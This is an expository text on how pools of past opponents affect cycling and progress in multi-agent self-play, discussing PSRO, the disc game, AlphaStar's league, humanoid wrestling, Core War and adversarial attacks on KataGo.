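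### Old opponents and old rewards

Reward memory stores past results, so at λ = 0.01 a win from 100 updates ago still affects a learner's choices, even if nobody plays the losing strategy any more. A pool stores past opponents, and the agent gets new rewards by playing them again with its current strategy. The pool therefore changes which opponents the agent must beat without changing how it scores its moves.

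In a small game such as rock-paper-scissors, remembering old results can be equivalent to training against a pool of past opponents. Rock's average payoff against an opponent's last ten mixed strategies equals its payoff against the average of those strategies, so fictitious play can be described either way. In a large game the two methods differ, because an old result shows only how the agent's old strategy did, and testing its new strategy requires a rematch.

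The simplest way to use a pool is to pick an opponent at random for each game. As the pool grows, the agent spends more of its games on opponents it beats easily. Prioritised sampling instead favours opponents that still beat the agent. If three stored opponents beat it in 10%, 30% and 60% of games, they make up the same shares of its training games.

A league adds agents that specialise in finding weaknesses. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) built a league to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game. Its main agents played against themselves and against past players chosen by prioritised sampling. "Main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents, while "league exploiters" trained against all past players. The exploiters periodically restarted from a policy that imitated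 human play, which kept their attacks varied.

None of this guarantees progress if no single strategy can beat the whole pool. Suppose an agent always plays rock, and its pool contains one opponent for each move. If ties don't count, prioritised sampling picks only paper, so the agent learns scissors. Rock then beats it, so it learns paper, and after that it learns rock again.

### Policy-space response oracles

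Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each round has three steps:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of stored policies.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture, and add it to the pool.

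The rule for choosing the mixture makes a large difference. The table shows one round under three rules, for a rock-paper-scissors pool that already contains rock and paper.

| Rule | Mixture to beat | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest policy only | All paper | −1 | 0 | 1 | Scissors |
| Equal weights | Half rock, half paper | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Paper |
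| Equilibrium of the pool | All paper | −1 | 0 | 1 | Scissors |

The first and third rules give the same reply here because paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between those two policies is always to play paper. In the next round, the first rule responds only to the newest policy, so it adds rock again and keeps cycling forever. The third rule stops because the equilibrium of a pool with all three moves is one third of each, which no reply can beat. Equal weighting is fictitious play, which keeps adding moves in ever longer runs of the same move.

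Equal weighting also depends on how many copies of each strategy are in the pool. Adding a second copy of scissors would raise its share from a third to a half, whereas under the equilibrium rule the two copies would split the original third.

PSRO produces a mixture of policies. In the example, the last policy added is scissors, which has an exploitability of 1, so a developer who deployed only that policy would gain nothing from the search having stopped. To use the mixture, as with the time average, the developer must store the old policies and pick among them at random.

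The method can also require a lot of computation. In the worst case the pool must include every strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues add that policies trained only against the equilibrium mixture may be unprepared for opponents outside it, so they gave every stored policy at least a small chance of selection.

### How a pool can widen a cycle

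*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* splits a game into a transitive part and a cyclic part to explain when plain self-play fails. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and the payoff is the difference between two ratings. A change that improves an agent against one opponent improves it against all of them, so self-play works. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, so beating the previous version doesn't show that an agent is stronger overall.

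The simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and an agent at (v₁, v₂) playing one at (w₁, w₂) earns

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

An agent gains the most against w by moving in the direction (w₂, −w₁), at right angles to w's position. An agent training against itself therefore circles the centre, as softmax learners do in rock-paper-scissors. Each version beats those from the last half lap but loses to those from the half lap before that. The game is relevant more broadly because sums of disc games can represent or closely approximate symmetric zero-sum games in general, as Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show.

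A new calculation shows that, in the disc game, training against a pool of past versions tilts each of the agent's steps outwards. Because payoffs are linear, training against a random past version has the same average effect as training against the pool's average position. That position trails behind the agent, and this lag causes the tilt.

Suppose the agent moves by 0.1 times the gradient of its payoff at each update. If it trains against its latest version, its distance from the centre grows by 0.5% per update, or about 1.4-fold per lap of 63 updates. If it trains against a random choice from its latest eleven versions, the distance grows by about 3% per update. Laps then take about 80 updates, and the distance grows roughly 13-fold per lap until the agent reaches the edge of the disc. Storing the whole history makes the laps even slower, but the agent still spirals outwards.

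Training against a pool of past opponents has the same effect as late rewards. In a purely cyclic game, it can strengthen the cycle in the latest strategy, even though the pool contains the strategies needed for a good mixture. Fictitious play avoids this problem by using the average strategy instead of the latest one.

The experiments in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* help separate these two uses of old agents. In one of its games, Colonel Blotto, two players divide ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Plain self-play did worst when only its final agent counted. When the comparison included all the agents it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed PSRO with either equal or equilibrium weights. Much of the benefit in Blotto therefore came from keeping old agents for the final mixture rather than from training against them. In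 the other game, Differentiable Lotto, self-play still came last, but by a smaller margin.

A variant of PSRO that trained agents only against opponents they already beat or tied did best in both games. Training this way keeps the population varied, whereas training agents against opponents that beat them would make them more alike. Rock, for example, would become more like scissors if it trained against paper.

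### Cycles at middling skill

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in most games that people play competitively form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The worst strategies lose to nearly everything and the best beat nearly everything, so there is little room for cycles at either end. In the middle, many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles.

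Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape by finding the equilibrium among a set of strategies and grouping the strategies it uses. They remove that group and repeat the process with the remaining strategies. A large group means that many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses at that level.

They also proved that the rules of Go allow a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Two players could identify themselves with a code, made by placing their opening stones on their own halves of the board. They could then look up in an agreed table which of them should win, and play accordingly. The opening can carry about 1,000 bits, enough to distinguish that many strategies. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so a learning program is unlikely to meet such a cycle.

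A larger pool of past opponents can stop a learner from cycling. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beats the other three, and a learner always adds the weakest move that beats its pool on average, replacing the oldest member. With room for one opponent, the learner cycles through rock, paper and scissors and never finds the fourth move. With room for two, starting from rock and paper, it still cycles, but each cycle takes six steps instead of three. With room for three, starting from rock, paper and scissors, none of the ordinary moves beats the pool on average, so the learner must add the fourth.

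Czarnecki and colleagues ran this learning rule on tables of results for real games. For most games they built about 1,000 agents from search programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose. The learner cycled in every real game when the pool was small. Larger pools let it reach stronger strategies before getting stuck in a cycle, and above a critical size it found the best strategies in almost every experiment. A single opponent was enough to prevent cycling in a purely transitive game, but no pool was large enough in the disc game.

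These experiments isolate the effect of the pool well because the learner has no reward scores to remember. But the rule picks the weakest strategy that qualifies, whereas a neural network might improve in larger jumps and skip part of a cycle. The agents also came from a few kinds of search program, so the widths may partly reflect how these programs vary.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found similar evidence in over a billion human games from two online chess sites. Non-transitivity was greatest at middling ratings, around 1300 to 1700, where most players are. They suggest that cycles make it hard to progress beyond this range, although the overlap between high non-transitivity and the most common ratings can't show that alone. In their simulations, learners that kept a fixed number of past opponents also needed a large pool to converge.

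If the spinning top is a good description, an agent that starts with more skill needs a smaller pool. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search and imitation of human play can each provide this head start. Most large systems use search, imitation or both alongside a pool, so it is hard to tell how much the pool contributes to their skill.

### Old opponents in simulated wrestling

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used PPO to train simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to wrestle in a ring. In each game, an agent played a randomly chosen past version of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues varied how old these versions could be, from only the latest version to any in the opponent's history.

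They then made the resulting agents compete. The table shows how often each agent won and lost on average against the other three. The remaining matches were draws.

| Opponents used in training | Humanoid: wins | Humanoid: losses | Ant: wins | Ant: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest 20% of history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
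| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training only against the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both ants and humanoids. Ants did best when trained against opponents from the whole history. Humanoids did much better with opponents from the newest half of the history than from all of it, probably because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and its opponent learns nothing. An untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring.

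Comparing agents that trained against the newest half of past opponents with agents that trained against the whole history is close to a controlled test of opponent age, because the learning rule stayed the same. PPO collects new games for each round of updates, so the agents differed in the age of their opponents but not in the age of the rewards they learned from. At iteration 3,000, the average opponent was 750 iterations old when drawn from the newest half and 1,500 when drawn from the whole history.

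The results provide less evidence about cycles. In a separate task, where two ants raced to opposite goals, Bansal and colleagues found that when agents trained against the latest opponent, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. A pool of opponents can fix this matchmaking failure even if there is no cycle. The wrestling agents did not form a cycle. In both tables of head-to-head results, the four can be ranked so that each beats all those below it, though three of the ants were nearly equal.

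Results elsewhere in the study suggest cycling. After very long training, win rates oscillated as agents adapted to their particular opponents. Bansal and colleagues responded by training three policies at once, each against the others and their past versions. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three trained separately, but the difference was small for ants.

The wrestling comparison used only four agents for each body, and different random starts often led to different behaviour. Both agents also lost 1,000 points for a draw, so the game was not zero-sum. Karthikeyan and Pant point out that the study did not measure exploitability, so a new opponent might still have beaten the best agents easily.

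The choice of test matters as much as the choice of pool. *Syllabus* (2024) compared self-play, random past opponents and prioritised sampling in a laser-tag game and found no difference. But it measured only how often the agents beat an opponent that moved at random, and agents caught in a cycle could all pass that test. The pools also stayed very small, because each run lasted 4,000 updates and added a copy only once every 800.

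### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a good game for studying cycles because many armies are strong against some opponents and weak against others. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a version limited to one map and one of the game's three races. They rated each method by Elo, a scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games. They also recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

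| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Itself only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions, equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| Half itself, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong but forgetful agent. Sampling past opponents equally made the agent far more reliable against its past versions but weaker overall, and the self-play agent would be expected to beat it about 90% of the time. Combining the two methods kept nearly all the benefits of both. Training against old opponents thus reduced forgetting at every setting, but using too many of them slowed learning.

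The 46% may not indicate cycling, because an agent that has stopped improving would score about 50% against a recent copy of itself without having forgotten anything. A plot of the agent's win rate by the age of the opposing version would be more informative, because a cycling agent should lose to certain old versions and beat both newer and older ones.

A second comparison added the exploiters. The last column measures how well the whole league does against the other leagues, and higher numbers mean the league is harder to exploit.

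| League | Elo rating of main agent | Performance of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters to self-play made a much larger difference than adding prioritised sampling. This suggests that an agent's own past is a limited source of opponents. Playing a stored version can expose a weakness that the agent had once learned to avoid, but an exploiter can find one that no past version exploited. However, each kind of exploiter adds more learners as well as different opponents, and the league measure includes the exploiters.

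Human data also complicates these results. In the same simplified game, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of only 149. Starting from a policy that imitated people raised the rating to 1020, and penalizing departures from that policy raised it to 1400. The penalty pulls the agent towards a fixed policy, which acts like forgetting in the softmax rule. All four methods in the first table used the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much self-play would have cycled without it.

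The full AlphaStar system trained twelve agents for 44 days and produced almost 900 stored players. It reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium among the stored players at different times and found that it put most of its weight on recent ones. One player stayed in the equilibrium for five days after its creation, then dropped out when newer agents dominated it. The researchers take this as evidence of steady progress with little forgetting or cycling.

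That evidence covers only strategies the league had found. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* notes that an agent that looks worse than another may belong to a cycle whose third member nobody has discovered. In a pool of only rock and paper, for example, paper looks simply better. Matches against people could reveal missing strategies, but AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it and plan against it.

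### Language models and Core War

Some recent projects replace the neural-network policy with a program written by a language model. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modified warriors, and the search kept those that did best against the champions of previous rounds. The language model did not learn, so reward memory played no part.

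Each new warrior had to face a set number of past champions, with 96 runs at each setting. As that number rose from one to ten, the total number of cycles across all runs fell by 77%. A cycle was any three warriors that beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors.

This is the most direct evidence here that a longer opponent history reduces non-transitivity among the resulting agents. But it measures which warriors beat which, rather than how strategies change over time. Three warriors can form a loop, in which each beats one of the others and loses to the other, even if the search never returns to an earlier strategy. Loops also arise by chance between evenly matched warriors. If coin tosses decided every match, a quarter of all groups of three would form one.

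Two features of the experiment make the effect of history harder to isolate. A new warrior fought all its chosen opponents at once, so a longer history also increased the number of warriors in each battle from two to many. Every search could also start from the code of all previous champions, even in the shortest setting, where the new warrior had to beat only the latest one.

Warriors became better at defeating human-written programs they had never faced, whatever the length of the history, so even a one-champion history didn't make the search cycle without progress. The warriors' behaviour also changed less from round to round as the search went on, whereas a growing cycle would have made it change more. Kumar and colleagues caution that this decline is partly a result of the setup, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing history.

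According to Kumar and colleagues, Dharna and colleagues (2025) had already used language models to write competing policies for games including a chase game, and Bachrach and colleagues (2025) had combined language models with PSRO to produce checkers players. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses language models to write policies for multi-agent games. Other work trains the language model itself through self-play, mainly to improve its general abilities. A better score on a reasoning test would not show whether the model's game strategies had cycled.

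### Gaps in Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned through self-play. They trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat the attacker. It won mainly by luring KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a larger, ring-shaped group. KataGo failed to notice that the ring was in danger until the attacker captured it. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

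Researchers call this a "cyclic attack" after the ring of stones, not after a strategy cycle. It still creates a non-transitive loop, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The simplest version of the spinning top model rules out such a loop between very strong and weak play, because it assumes that every strategy at one level beats every strategy at the levels below.

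Even so, KataGo may never have encountered enough of these positions to learn a defence, so the gap is not evidence that its training cycled. In a cycle, it would have learned a defence and then lost it. Attacking saved versions from throughout its training would help to distinguish these explanations, because the weakness should disappear and return in a cycle but persist if KataGo never learned a defence.

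Attempts to remove the weakness fit the second explanation better. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training defenders against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some defended programs resisted known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences, mostly with variations on the same ring-shaped trap. The defences failed because they generalised too narrowly, not because defenders regained old weaknesses while learning to resist new attacks, which would have suggested a cycle.

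The Go experiments do not isolate the effect of an opponent pool either. KataGo combines its network with search, and the attacker could consult KataGo's network while planning its own moves, which ordinary opponents cannot do. Repeated training against new attackers also added unfamiliar strategies as well as older versions of the same program. A direct test would train two otherwise identical Go programs, one against its own latest version and one against a large pool of opponents, and then train a new attacker against each.
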